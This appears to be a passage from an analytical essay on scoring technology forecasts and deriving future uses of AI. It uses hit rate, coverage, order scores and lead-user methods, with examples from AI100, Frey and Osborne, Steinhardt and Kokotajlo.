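Even a study that solved all these problems would measure only half of what a planner needs to know. The *hit rate* is the share of a forecast's stated predictions that came true:

hit rate = predictions that came true ÷ predictions made

*Coverage* is the share of the uses that became important which the forecast had named:

coverage = important uses the forecast named ÷ all important uses within its scope

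Engineers who test search engines use much the same two measures, which they call precision and recall. Suppose a forecaster predicts five uses and four come true, but only two of those four become important. In all, ten uses within the forecast's scope become important. The hit rate is 80 per cent and the coverage is 20 per cent. A reviewer who checks only the five predictions will praise the forecast, but a school that used it to plan its courses will have prepared for just two of the ten important uses.

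All four studies in the table start from statements that forecasters made. Mullins's team extracted 769 statements from its documents and then looked for evidence about each. A use that nobody wrote down never entered the database, so omitting it could not lower a forecast's score. Fye and colleagues found that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen, but that finding also covers only the events the experts thought to mention.

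Magazine lists of promising technologies suit a coverage test because their editors claim to have picked the technologies that will matter most. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the forecasts of MIT's *Technology Review*.

### A procedure for measuring coverage

Coverage is simple to calculate, but deciding what to count is harder, and a scorer can raise or lower the result at almost every stage. The steps below limit that freedom.

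1. Fix the scope before looking at any outcomes. Write down the period, the place and the subjects that the forecasters said they would cover, in their own words where possible.
2. Take the list of important uses from somebody else, ideally somebody who had no interest in the forecast. Keep that source's divisions. A scorer who splits one missed field into five, or merges five into one, changes the result without learning anything.
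3. Match the two lists strictly. Count a use only if the forecasters named it and expected it to matter. By this rule the ARPANET's planners missed mail, because they named it but called it unimportant.
4. Match them again generously. Count a use if the forecasters mentioned it anywhere, or if it plainly belongs under one of their headings. Ignore any heading so broad that it would match everything.
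5. Separate omissions from deliberate exclusions, which lie outside the forecast's scope. Remove excluded uses from both halves of the fraction, and say which ones they were.

Two people should do the matching separately and report where they disagreed. A wide gap between the strict and generous scores means that the forecasters mentioned many uses without firmly predicting them.

### The eight domains of 2016 against the fields of 2026

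The 2016 AI100 report suits this test well because its panel set out eight clear domains. The report covered everyday life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so any score in 2026 is provisional.

One list of outcomes comes from the twelve main findings of the 2026 AI100 panel. Smith reports that they cover creative work, mathematics, software development, science, cybersecurity, military uses, and artificial pictures, sound and video. Because the panel set out to describe what had changed, its findings are weighted towards surprises. A second list, from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), corrects for this. The report has chapters on science, medicine and education, and its chapter on technical performance covers software, mathematics, finance, law and driving. The two lists together contain eleven fields, excluding military uses.

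| Field | Who listed it in 2026 | Strict match in 2016 | Generous match in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | AI Index | Yes | Yes |
| Education | AI Index | Yes | Yes |
| Driving | AI Index | Yes | Yes |
| Creative work | AI100 | No | Yes, under entertainment |
| Cybersecurity | AI100 | No | Yes, under public safety and security |
| Software development | Both | No | No |
| Mathematics | Both | No | No |
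| Scientific research | Both | No | No |
| Faked pictures, voices and video | AI100 | No | No |
| Finance | AI Index | No | No |
| Law | AI Index | No | No |
| Coverage | | 3 of 11 (27%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The 2016 panel also had a domain called "employment and the workplace". It does not count here, because every paid job would fit under it, which would raise the generous score to nearly 100 per cent.

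The score depends heavily on the choice of outcome list. The strict score is 0 of 6 using only the 2026 panel's findings and 3 of 8 using only the AI Index. Neither source is truly independent of the forecast, since the same Stanford project commissioned both AI100 reports and the AI Index began within it. A lenient scorer might also count cloned voices under public safety, because they are a tool for fraud, and raise the generous score to 6 of 11. Working from the full text of the 2026 report would add more fields. Infobae, for example, reports that the panel warns about AI toys and chatbots that act as children's friends.

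Military uses are missing from the table because the panel deliberately excluded them. A defender of the forecast could argue that mathematics and scientific research are not part of city life either. Removing both gives 3 of 9 on the strict count and 5 of 9 on the generous one. That argument does not work for software development, which employs large numbers of people in North American cities.

The panel also narrowed its subject in a way that deserves less leniency. Grosz and Stone explain that it concentrated on "specialized AI technologies", meaning methods tailored to particular applications, because general intelligence was much further from realisation. Leaving out general-purpose systems for that reason is a prediction, unlike leaving out soldiers, which is a decision about which readers to serve. If scorers accept such a prediction as an exclusion, forecasters can excuse an omission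 by citing the mistaken belief that caused it.

The same eight domains would score very well on hit rate. But Grosz and Stone describe them as areas where AI was "already starting to affect urban life", so a prediction that AI would matter there was almost certain to be right when the panel made it.

Muehlhauser's complaint about missing baselines also applies to coverage, though a crude baseline is easy to make here. Suppose a clerk in 2016 had copied out the names of the fifteen US cabinet departments. On the strict count, transportation, education, and health would have matched the same three fields as the seventeen specialists' headings. The clerk would have needed more entries and would have explained nothing about how AI might help a doctor or a teacher. But the equal score suggests that the specialists' knowledge of the technology contributed little to their choice of headings.

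### Whether tasks fell in the expected order

Coverage measures only whether a forecast named each use. A forecaster can name the right uses but expect them in the wrong order, which matters to anyone deciding what to prepare for first. Surveys of AI researchers make this easy to test because they include predicted dates.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at various tasks. The paper's summary gives dates for six of these tasks. The full survey also covered simple programming, the Putnam competition (a hard mathematics contest for university students), and research mathematics good enough for leading journals.

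| Task | Date researchers expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2024 | Done |
| Write code for simple algorithms | around 2024 | Done |
| Write a high-school essay | 2026 | Done |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Only on chosen routes |
| Work in retail | 2031 | Not done |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | Not done |
| Win the Putnam competition | around 2050 | Done |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not done |
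| Prove theorems for leading journals | around 2060 | Done |

The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, AI models outperformed human baselines on competition-level mathematics. Their scores on a standard test of fixing bugs in real software had risen from 60 to nearly 100 per cent. By November, the AI100 panel listed mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming.

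A simple score for order uses pairs of tasks:

order score = pairs that the forecasters put in the right order ÷ pairs whose real order is known

Five of the nine tasks are done and four are not, so the real order is known for 20 pairs (5 × 4). The researchers expected translation, simple code and essays to come before all four unfinished tasks, which gives 12 correct pairs. They put the Putnam competition ahead of surgery but behind trucks, retail and bestsellers, which adds one more. They put research mathematics behind all four, which adds none. The order score is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent, compared with about half for a random ordering.

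All seven mistakes involve mathematics. The researchers put every known pair without mathematics in the right order, which is impressive for a survey taken six years before ChatGPT, but they were wrong about mathematics by several decades. A likely reason is that they judged it by how hard it is for people and gave too little weight to how easily a computer can check proofs.

This is a small test, and some of the entries are debatable. It is hard to say when a machine has outperformed a shop assistant, and a publisher may not reveal how much of a bestseller came from AI. Without those two tasks, 7 of 10 pairs are correct. If trucks count as done, because a few do carry freight without drivers, 13 of 18 are correct. The score stays between 65 and 72 per cent, and every wrong pair still involves mathematics.

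Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the survey in late 2019 and found that researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. Respondents gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and first-time respondents held views similar to those from 2016.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than three years of progress does. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave an even chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, but an even chance of it automating all human jobs within 120 years. Some delay between a capability and its adoption is reasonable, but 75 years is a long one. A scorer who treats just one of these answers as "what researchers believed" can change their apparent timeline by a factor of nearly three.

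A survey of this sort cannot measure its respondents' coverage, because the people who wrote the questions chose the tasks. In 2016, the question writers included mathematics, and the respondents placed it near the end of their timelines.

### Hindsight in the scorer

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in the 1970s. He gave people accounts of little-known historical events, told some of them how the events had ended, and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told the ending rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

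A scorer in 2026 faces the same difficulty with mathematics. Computers could already check formal proofs in 2016, but few of the specialists who knew this saw easy checking as a reason to expect rapid progress, though the connection now seems obvious. A fair scorer can still record the omission, but should not call it careless without finding someone who made the argument at the time.

Hindsight can also lead people to judge a forecast too soon. A column in VentureBeat (2017) mocked the Grace survey within months of its release. The columnist called the twelve-year estimate for self-driving vehicles "ridiculous" because carmakers were already talking about 2020. He also thought the experts were ten years late in expecting a computer to win at the board game Go in 2027, since Google's program had just done so. But the survey question was about a program that trained on no more games than a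 human champion plays, and Google's had trained on millions. The columnist also predicted that humans would still write the code that powers a bot even in 100 or 200 years. Nine years later, most trucks still needed human drivers, and software development was among the first fields that AI had transformed.

Whoever writes down the scope should do so before reading the outcome list, and whoever matches entries should, if possible, not know which forecaster wrote them. It also helps to score several forecasts from the same year against the same list. If all of them missed mathematics, that shows how hard it was to foresee, but if one included it, the scorer can look for what that forecaster knew or did differently.

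Scorers should also choose their forecasts by a rule. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes, with believers listing predictions that look prescient and sceptics listing famous failures. Somebody picked the 2016 AI100 report because it looked wrong, so it is an anecdote too.

### Fanciful forecasts and long lists

If reviewers measure coverage, a forecaster can get a perfect score by naming every possible use. To compare forecasters, a scorer can instead give each one 100 points, spread them evenly over the uses on that forecaster's list, and count the points that land on uses that became important.

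| Forecaster | Uses named | Came true | Important | Hit rate | Coverage | Points on important uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 15% | 30 |
| Broad | 40 | 20 | 16 | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Fanciful | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 4% | 100% | 2 |

Hit rate alone favours a cautious forecaster, while coverage alone favours a fanciful one whose list is too long for a planner to use. Dividing a fixed number of points evenly among the entries on each list puts the broad forecaster first, because each entry on a longer list carries less weight. It is better still to ask forecasters to divide the points themselves and to give some to a catch-all entry for uses they haven't listed. Old forecasts rarely contain such weights, so a scorer usually has to split the points evenly or by the number of pages given to each subject.

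Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the present, as Kahn and Wiener did with human hibernation. They gave it two entries, one for hours or days and one for months or years, and both were among the four that the judges rated worst. The other two were cheap defence against ballistic missiles and the peaceful use of nuclear explosives. These sound just as fanciful today, but the US government was working on both in 1967. Its Project Plowshare had already blown a crater more than 300 metres wide in the Nevada desert to test whether engineers could dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. A forecaster who listed the peaceful use of nuclear explosives was copying a current project, as were the forecasters who wrote about self-driving cars fifty years later.

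## How to derive uses from what a technology can do

The forecasters who expected nuclear explosives to dig harbours and those who treated driverless cars as the main example of AI both started from projects already under way. A forecaster can instead start from what a technology can do and work out, in five steps, which jobs it could do, including jobs nobody has proposed.

1. Describe the capability without naming a use.
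2. Project its cost and quality.
3. List the tasks across the economy that need it.
4. Combine it with complementary technologies that exist or probably will.
5. Rank the results by their size and by how little attention they get.

The worked example is a system that predicts the next word of a text well and cheaply, which is how somebody might have described it in 2016. Phones already had a weak version that suggested words as people typed. Every fact in the example was public by the end of 2016, although picking this capability over others takes hindsight.

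### Describing the capability

"Predictive keyboard" is a poor description because it already implies a use. The psychologist Tony McCaffrey developed the *generic-parts technique* to strip uses out of descriptions of physical objects. A person lists an object's parts and breaks each one into smaller parts where possible. If the description of a part implies a use, they replace it with a description of the part's material and shape.

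*Innovation relies on the obscure* (Bownds, 2012) reprints McCaffrey's instructions along with one of his test problems. People have to fasten two heavy steel rings together using a long candle, a match and a small steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. The word "wick" suggests burning, but a wick is also a string. Somebody who describes it that way can scrape off the wax with the edge of the cube and tie the rings together with the wick.

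In McCaffrey's *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012), people who had learned the technique solved 67 per cent more problems than a control group. The test had eight problems, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem*, so a gain of that size would take someone from three solutions to five. This is a large effect, but the test suited the technique, because the solutions depended on the kind of obscure features it helps people notice. People also knew the goal, as in Duncker's candle problem, so the result is better evidence that the technique helps people describe a capability than that it helps them find uses for one.

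Software has no material or shape, so the forecaster has to describe what goes in, what comes out and what the system learns from.

| First description | Use it implies | More generic description |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a word | Helping someone type | Gives a probability to every symbol that could come next |
| Works on messages | Writing to people | Works on any sequence of symbols, including program code, formulas and chess moves |
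| Completes a phrase | Saving keystrokes | Extends a sequence one symbol at a time, or scores a sequence that somebody else wrote |
| Learns from what users type | Personalising a phone | Learns from any large collection of sequences, without people labelling them |

The second row already suggests a use beyond keyboards. Researchers had shown in 2012 that program code is more predictable than English, so a system that predicts words well should predict code even better.

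Predicting text well requires some knowledge of its subject. A system needs some geography to predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", and some mathematics to predict the next line of a proof. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began offering a prize for compressing Wikipedia, based on similar reasoning, because a program that predicts text better can also compress it further. If this reasoning is right, a good enough predictor can answer questions on any subject that people have written about.

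### Projecting cost and quality

Researchers in 2016 measured the quality of such systems by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a system is choosing between:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per word, in bits)

In February 2016 a team at Google cut the best perplexity for a single system on a standard test from 51.3 to 30.0 (about 5.7 to 4.9 bits per word). A forecaster could have extended that trend, but nobody knew which jobs a system with a perplexity of 15 could do.

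It is easier to work backwards from the job and ask how often the system would have to succeed. If people can discard bad attempts, then

cost per usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance that an attempt works

Suppose a person charges $50 for a short piece of work and the machine attempts it for one cent. If someone who earns $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, the checking adds $2.50 to the cost of each one.

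| Chance that an attempt works | Cost if a program checks it for almost nothing | Cost if a person checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $0.02 | $5.02 |
| 1 in 20 | $0.20 | $50.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $2,510 |

An unreliable text generator has to succeed about once in twenty tries to be worth using if a person must check its work, but one success in 1,000 is enough if a program can check it. A forecaster in 2016 could therefore have expected its early uses to include work that computers can check. Programmers already ran automatic tests on their code, and in 2014 mathematicians had finished a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls.

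The formula overestimates the machine's performance because it treats attempts as independent, when a real system may make the same mistake every time, and because it ignores errors that tests miss. But a forecaster could be wrong about the chance of success by a factor of a hundred and still conclude that software and mathematics belonged on the list.

### Scoring tasks, and the assumptions of 2013

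A forecaster can list tasks using O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what people do in each occupation. Researchers have used it to compare work across the whole economy with what a technology can do. Two of the best-known studies, ten years apart, reached nearly opposite conclusions about creative work.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 per cent of US workers were in jobs at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they took 70 of 702 occupations and marked each as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They then picked nine O\*NET measures to represent three obstacles that they thought engineers would not soon overcome:

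- **perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- **creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- **social intelligence:** perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A program learned how the nine measures related to the 70 labels. It gave every occupation a score *f*, which it converted into a probability:

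probability of computerisation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero means 50 per cent. Writers and authors came out at 3.8 per cent, a score of about −3.2.

To test the program, Frey and Osborne repeatedly hid half the labels and had it predict them. On average, it gave a job they had labelled automatable a higher score than one they had not about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that their judgements were consistent with the nine measures, but it does not show whether either would match the future. If researchers in 2013 believed that originality protects a job, they would label jobs accordingly, choose originality as a measure, and find that the two agreed, even if they were wrong.

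The approach even missed a use that Frey and Osborne had identified earlier in the same paper. Reasoning from the capability and the available data, they wrote that large databases of code might lead to algorithms that "learn how to write programs to satisfy specifications", and that these would probably surpass human programmers eventually. But their program estimated a 4.2 per cent chance of computerisation for developers of software applications, because none of the nine measures recorded how much past work a machine could learn from.

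Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored tasks instead of whole jobs. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, worked separately through O\*NET's list of 19,265 tasks and the more general activities behind them, and put each into one of three groups: no exposure, direct exposure, and exposure only with additional software. The main measure gives the last group half weight:

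exposure = share directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with extra software

If two of an occupation's ten tasks are directly exposed and four need extra software, its exposure is 40 per cent, because tasks that need extra software count half. On average, about 15 per cent of tasks were directly exposed. Including extra software raised the share to between 47 and 56 per cent, which shows how much exposure depends on complementary technologies.

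The table shows the five occupations that the human raters placed highest on the main measure.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne: chance of computerisation | Eloundou and colleagues: exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 77.8% |

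A job can be highly exposed without disappearing, so the two columns measure different things and only the order is worth comparing. All five occupations were among the 265 that Frey and Osborne considered safest. Mathematicians had a 4.7 per cent chance of being automated in the earlier study, but the later raters judged all of their tasks to be exposed once extra software was available. The later study also found higher exposure in better-paid jobs and in jobs that depend on writing and programming.

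People turned the 2013 ranking into career advice. Lewis Silkin's *The 702 jobs at risk of being replaced by robots* (2013), a law firm's summary, told readers that low-skilled workers would have to move into creative and social tasks. The White House report of December 2016 took a similar view. It held that AI could not yet replace human creativity or judgement and that people doing routine work were most at risk in the near term, according to Feldman's *White House Frames AI Policy* (2017). Feldman also notes that the report cited a much lower estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which put only 9 per cent of jobs at risk of disappearing entirely.

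The 2023 study also makes assumptions. Its raters imagined a worker using ChatGPT or a similar OpenAI page with a model that handled text and code, and they treated image handling as extra software. They knew language models well, but most did not work in the occupations they were judging. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs relying on science and critical thinking were less exposed to the models of the day, but they warned that some tasks might look different once models improved. Three years later, the AI100 panel named science among the fields that AI had changed. A reader who treated the 2023 scores as permanent would have repeated the mistake of 2013.

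A newer kind of measure tests models on real tasks instead of relying on raters' guesses. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the person or better in just under half the comparisons. But the tasks can all be done on a computer and come with full written instructions, so a test like this can include a nurse's paperwork but not her work at the bedside.

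The scoring criteria that date least describe the task without referring to what machines currently find hard. For the next-word predictor of 2016, a forecaster could ask whether a worker receives and produces sequences of symbols, how many past examples exist, and who would catch a mistake. Application developers, mathematicians, lawyers and call-centre staff all score well on the first two questions, while a nurse setting up a ventilator does not. None of the questions lowers a job's score for requiring originality.

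### Combining the capability with its complements

*Morphological analysis* is a way to go through combinations without relying on whichever ones come to mind. The user chooses the features that matter, lists the options for each, writes out every combination, and only then strikes out the impossible ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it to list possible types of jet engine.

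For the predictor, one feature is the kind of text and another is the complement. All three complements below existed in 2016.

| Kind of text | A person reads the result | A program checks the result | Speech recognition and a synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and reports | First drafts | Forms with every field filled in correctly | Dictation that turns rambling speech into a letter |
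| Conversation | Suggested replies for call-centre staff | Language practice with marked exercises | Telephone assistants; callers who impersonate someone |
| Program code | Suggested lines for a programmer | Programs that pass a set of tests | Programming for people who can't use a keyboard |
| Formal proofs | Hints for a mathematician | Proofs that a computer finds and checks | (nothing obvious) |

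Some of these cells were close to existing products. Google had offered suggested replies to emails since November 2015, and phones had voice assistants. The middle column contains automatic programming and automatic proof, neither of which had a domain in the AI100 panel's forecast that year. The grid also suggests telephone fraud, which people can easily overlook when they list only the uses they hope for.

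Zwicky's method has much less experimental support than McCaffrey's. Its main advantage is logical, since a complete grid gives dull and strange combinations the same chance of being considered. But a person still chooses the features. Someone who left out formal proofs because they aren't ordinary text would have a complete grid with no mathematics in it. Grids also grow quickly. This one has 12 cells, but five features with four options each would give 4⁵, or 1,024.

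### Ranking by size and neglect

A simple way to rank the results is to set aside the uses that already have a chapter in current forecasts and sort the rest by how many people do the work. The figures below are approximate counts of US workers in 2016. The last column uses the AI100 panel's domains, again excluding "employment and the workplace", as a guide to what was getting attention.

| Work | US workers | A domain of its own in 2016? |
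|---|---|---|
| Teaching in schools | 3 million | Yes |
| Answering customers | 2.7 million | No |
| Writing software | 1.2 million | No |
| Practising law | 600,000 | No |
| Research by mathematicians | 3,000 | No |

With teaching set aside, customer service and software come first. They are among the occupations where researchers later saw the first signs of AI affecting young people's employment. The match is encouraging, but the table has only five rows, and someone who knew the outcome chose them.

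A new theorem or drug can affect millions of people who had no part in discovering it. Counting workers leaves those people out and puts mathematics last, so a forecaster also needs to ask how far the results spread.

### Forecasts that began from capability

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, centred his forecast on that spread. He defined the AI he had in mind by its ability to automate all the human activities that speed up science and technology. He argued that progress depends on the number of minds working on it. If AI systems could do research, including research into building more of themselves, new ideas would lead to more researchers, who would then produce more ideas. He estimated that such systems had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060.

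It is too early to judge those dates. The definition also sets a high bar, since a system that did nine tenths of a scientist's work would not meet it, and it is little help in predicting uses that might arrive sooner. But Karnofsky also warned against expecting AI to replace truck drivers first, then teachers, then doctors and finally scientists. He has been right so far, because AI was proving publishable theorems when people still drove most trucks.

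In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, roughly followed the first three steps of the procedure. He criticised "zeroth-order" forecasts, which take the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He measured rates of improvement instead and extended them to 2030. The resulting description mostly avoids naming jobs. It covers how fast a model would work, how many copies could run at once, how they would share what they learned, and what kinds of data they would understand. For example, he estimated that the computers used to train one model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months.

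He then looked for work that suits a model's strengths, needs no slow experiments, and either splits into reliable small steps or has an automatic way to check the result. Mathematics met all three conditions, as did hacking and parts of machine-learning research and social science.

| What Steinhardt expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028 (the median on a forecasting site he cited) | Too late; two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025 |
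| By 2030, better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Largely achieved, years early |
| Hacking at a superhuman level | On course; in 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for most of the work in a spying campaign |
| Five times the speed of human thought, or about 1,900 words a minute | Achieved; many commercial models are faster |
| Works alone for several human working days | On course; agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
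| Masters physical machines later than digital tools | Right so far |
| Millions of copies learn from their users and pool the results every day | Not yet |
| Great skill at manipulating people | Unclear |

Where Steinhardt was wrong about mathematics, he was too cautious, even though many readers in 2023 found his forecast extreme. He named software, cybersecurity, mathematics and scientific research, which are four of the eleven fields used to test the coverage of the 2016 AI100 report. On the strict count, the AI100 panel had named three others, which were medicine, education and driving. Together the two lists cover seven of the eleven fields, so a forecaster would do well to use both approaches. Steinhardt had an advantage in this comparison because he wrote seven years later, when GPT-4 was already available.

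In 2021, when GPT-3 existed but ChatGPT did not, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026 (*What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo 2021). He later told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that at each stage he had asked, "What's the obvious next step once you've got this?" A model that predicts text can also generate it, so it can serve as a chatbot. A chatbot that writes notes to itself can work towards better answers. Several such models can then check and direct one another, an arrangement he called a bureaucracy and developers now call an agent framework.

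| What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Intense hype in 2023, with revenue that soon covers training costs | Right |
| By 2025, developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Right |
| In 2026, AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| No visible effect on world economic growth by 2026 | Right; the third AI100 panel found none in macroeconomic data |
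| A fight over chip exports between the US and China in 2024 | Right event, but US controls came in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | Wrong |
| Chatbots' growth slows in 2024 as the novelty fades | Wrong |
| Developers create agents by training models on games such as Diplomacy | Wrong; they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research |
| AI friends play video games with their users | Wrong as a main use |
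| AI propaganda divides the internet into separate political territories | Mostly wrong, though its influence is hard to measure |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Daniel Kokotajlo "got it all right" in *What 2026 Looks Like*, then lists several exceptions. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) counts more carefully, breaking the chapters for 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims, and its result is less flattering but still impressive.

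| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

One person scored the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the percentages are approximate. The scorer thought that the technical claims had held up better than those about society, and that Kokotajlo, like Steinhardt, had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

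Kokotajlo's mistake about video games shows why a forecaster should project costs before listing uses. He knew developers could train a model to play games, but he told Collier he had not considered how expensive it would be for a model to process video in real time, or how little extra money a company would earn from it. "I should have done more napkin math," he said. The same arithmetic favours mathematics and coding as training material, because a computer can mark millions of attempts cheaply.

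His forecast about propaganda failed for a different reason. He still thinks most of the techniques he described are possible, but he had assumed that technology companies would keep taking political sides, as he believed they were doing in 2021, and that their opponents would respond by building a separate internet. He had worked out the technology's next steps from what it could do, but predicted its social effects by assuming that the politics of the time would continue.

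These forecasts are reasonable evidence that people can reason from a capability to its consequences several years ahead. We can't infer much from them about how often such reasoning succeeds, because Kokotajlo's essay became famous after much of it came true, and nobody has collected the similar essays whose predictions failed.

### Lists too long to use

A forecaster who follows the procedure will end up with far too many uses. If 15 per cent of O\*NET's 19,265 tasks pass the test, about 2,900 remain, and pairing each with four complements gives more than 11,000 combinations. No planner can prepare for that many, and a list that long would do badly when a scorer divides 100 points among its entries.

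Grouping tasks by a shared feature helps more than cutting tasks from the list. Thousands of tasks may share a feature such as an easy automatic check, and a planner can prepare for the group without knowing which of its tasks will matter. For the predictor of 2016, "work in which a program can check the result" would have been a more useful entry than several hundred separate tasks in software and mathematics.

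The other main weakness is that people tend to describe a capability in terms of a product they have used. Frey and Osborne asked about "state of the art computer-controlled equipment", which in 2013 suggested robots and sorting software. Eloundou and colleagues named ChatGPT. These wordings made the raters' task clearer but tied the results to their year. One precaution is to score the tasks twice, once for the current product and once for the generic capability at a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the error rate. A survey of current products would miss the tasks that pass only the second time.

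The worked example also leaves out the hardest choice, which is what capability to start from. A forecaster in 2016 could have applied the five steps just as carefully to recognising images, playing games or controlling a robot arm, and each would have produced a long, plausible list of uses. The AI100 panel mentioned conversational systems, but only as one trend among many, and the procedure would not have helped it see that next-word prediction deserved the most attention.

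## How to find uses that have already begun

A few people often start using a technology for something before any forecast mentions it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on general text from the web and did not design it for programming. In July 2020, weeks after the company began letting outsiders try it, a developer named Sharif Shameem posted a video of the model turning plain-English descriptions of web pages into working code. The 2016 AI100 forecast did not include software development among its domains, but anyone following such experiments could have added it two years before ChatGPT. Watching early users also helps a forecaster decide which capability to start from, because people tend to put their spare time into things that are beginning to work.

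### Lead users

In *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel (1988) uses the term *lead users* for people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and would gain a great deal from meeting it. He argues that ordinary customers are poor guides to new uses because their ideas come from products they already know. Lead users are just as limited by their experience, but they have already faced conditions that other people will face later.

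He and his colleague Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in a device. Experts told them that engineers were packing boards ever more densely. The two then surveyed 136 users of such software and found a distinct group of 38 whose boards were denser and who were less satisfied with the systems they could buy. In this group, 87 per cent had built their own design system, compared with 1 per cent of the rest.

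Specialists from five lead-user firms then described the best system that engineers could build with existing technology. To exclude wishful ideas, the researchers allowed only features that at least one of the firms already had working. They sent the description to other users along with two alternatives, all under neutral labels, and 71 people gave usable answers.

| System | First choice | Average stated chance of buying at $150,000 |
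|---|---|---|
| Lead users' concept | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| Respondent's current system | 9.8% | not asked |
| A lead user's system for curved boards | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Best system on the market | 4.9% | 20.0% |

Respondents preferred the lead users' concept to the best commercial system, even at twice the price. But they didn't have to spend any money, and a design that combines the best features of several firms ought to beat a single product. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that the researchers had to choose a trend first. Von Hippel accepts that other trends may have been equally important, and people who were ahead on density would not necessarily have revealed a use unrelated to density.

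In 2002 Gary Lilien and colleagues compared projects at the American manufacturer 3M. The company forecast annual sales of $146 million by the fifth year for projects that began with lead users, against $18 million for the others. Because these are 3M's own forecasts and only five projects had used the method, the true advantage may be much smaller.

### How to find lead users

The traditional way to find lead users is *pyramiding*, in which a researcher asks an expert to name someone who knows more about the subject, then asks that person the same question, and so on. It works because people with a strong interest in a field can usually name someone more expert than themselves, according to *Searching for Lead User Innovations*. But it is slow, typically taking four skilled people about four months.

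*Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings* (Kaulartz and von Hippel, 2018) describes a faster way to find uses that have already begun. Surveys in ten countries found that between 1.5 and 9.6 per cent of people had developed or improved a product for their own use. About nine in ten of these people said money was not their motive, so most have little reason to keep their inventions secret, and many describe them online. An analyst collects public posts about a subject and uses software to filter them by meaning, while an expert examines the results and helps improve the filters. The analyst then checks whether posts and web searches about each invention are becoming more common. Kaulartz and von Hippel tried this on kiteboarding equipment, found commercially valuable inventions, and estimated that two people could do such a study in a week.

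The method misses companies that adapt a technology for private profit, because they seldom post about it. It suits AI better than most industrial products, since many people experiment with AI at home. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) compared discussions in ordinary open-source software projects with those in communities around open AI models, which anyone can download. Software users mostly discussed faults and improvements, while the main topic among model users was how to use the models. One model user had connected a model to local Excel spreadsheets. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who adapt open models, points out that researchers have concentrated on the sites where developers publish models and know much less about what users do with them.

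### What people do with chatbots

Once lead users have revealed a use, usage records show how common it is. The largest published study of such records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards. To protect privacy, they had a language model, rather than researchers, read the messages and sort them into 24 categories.

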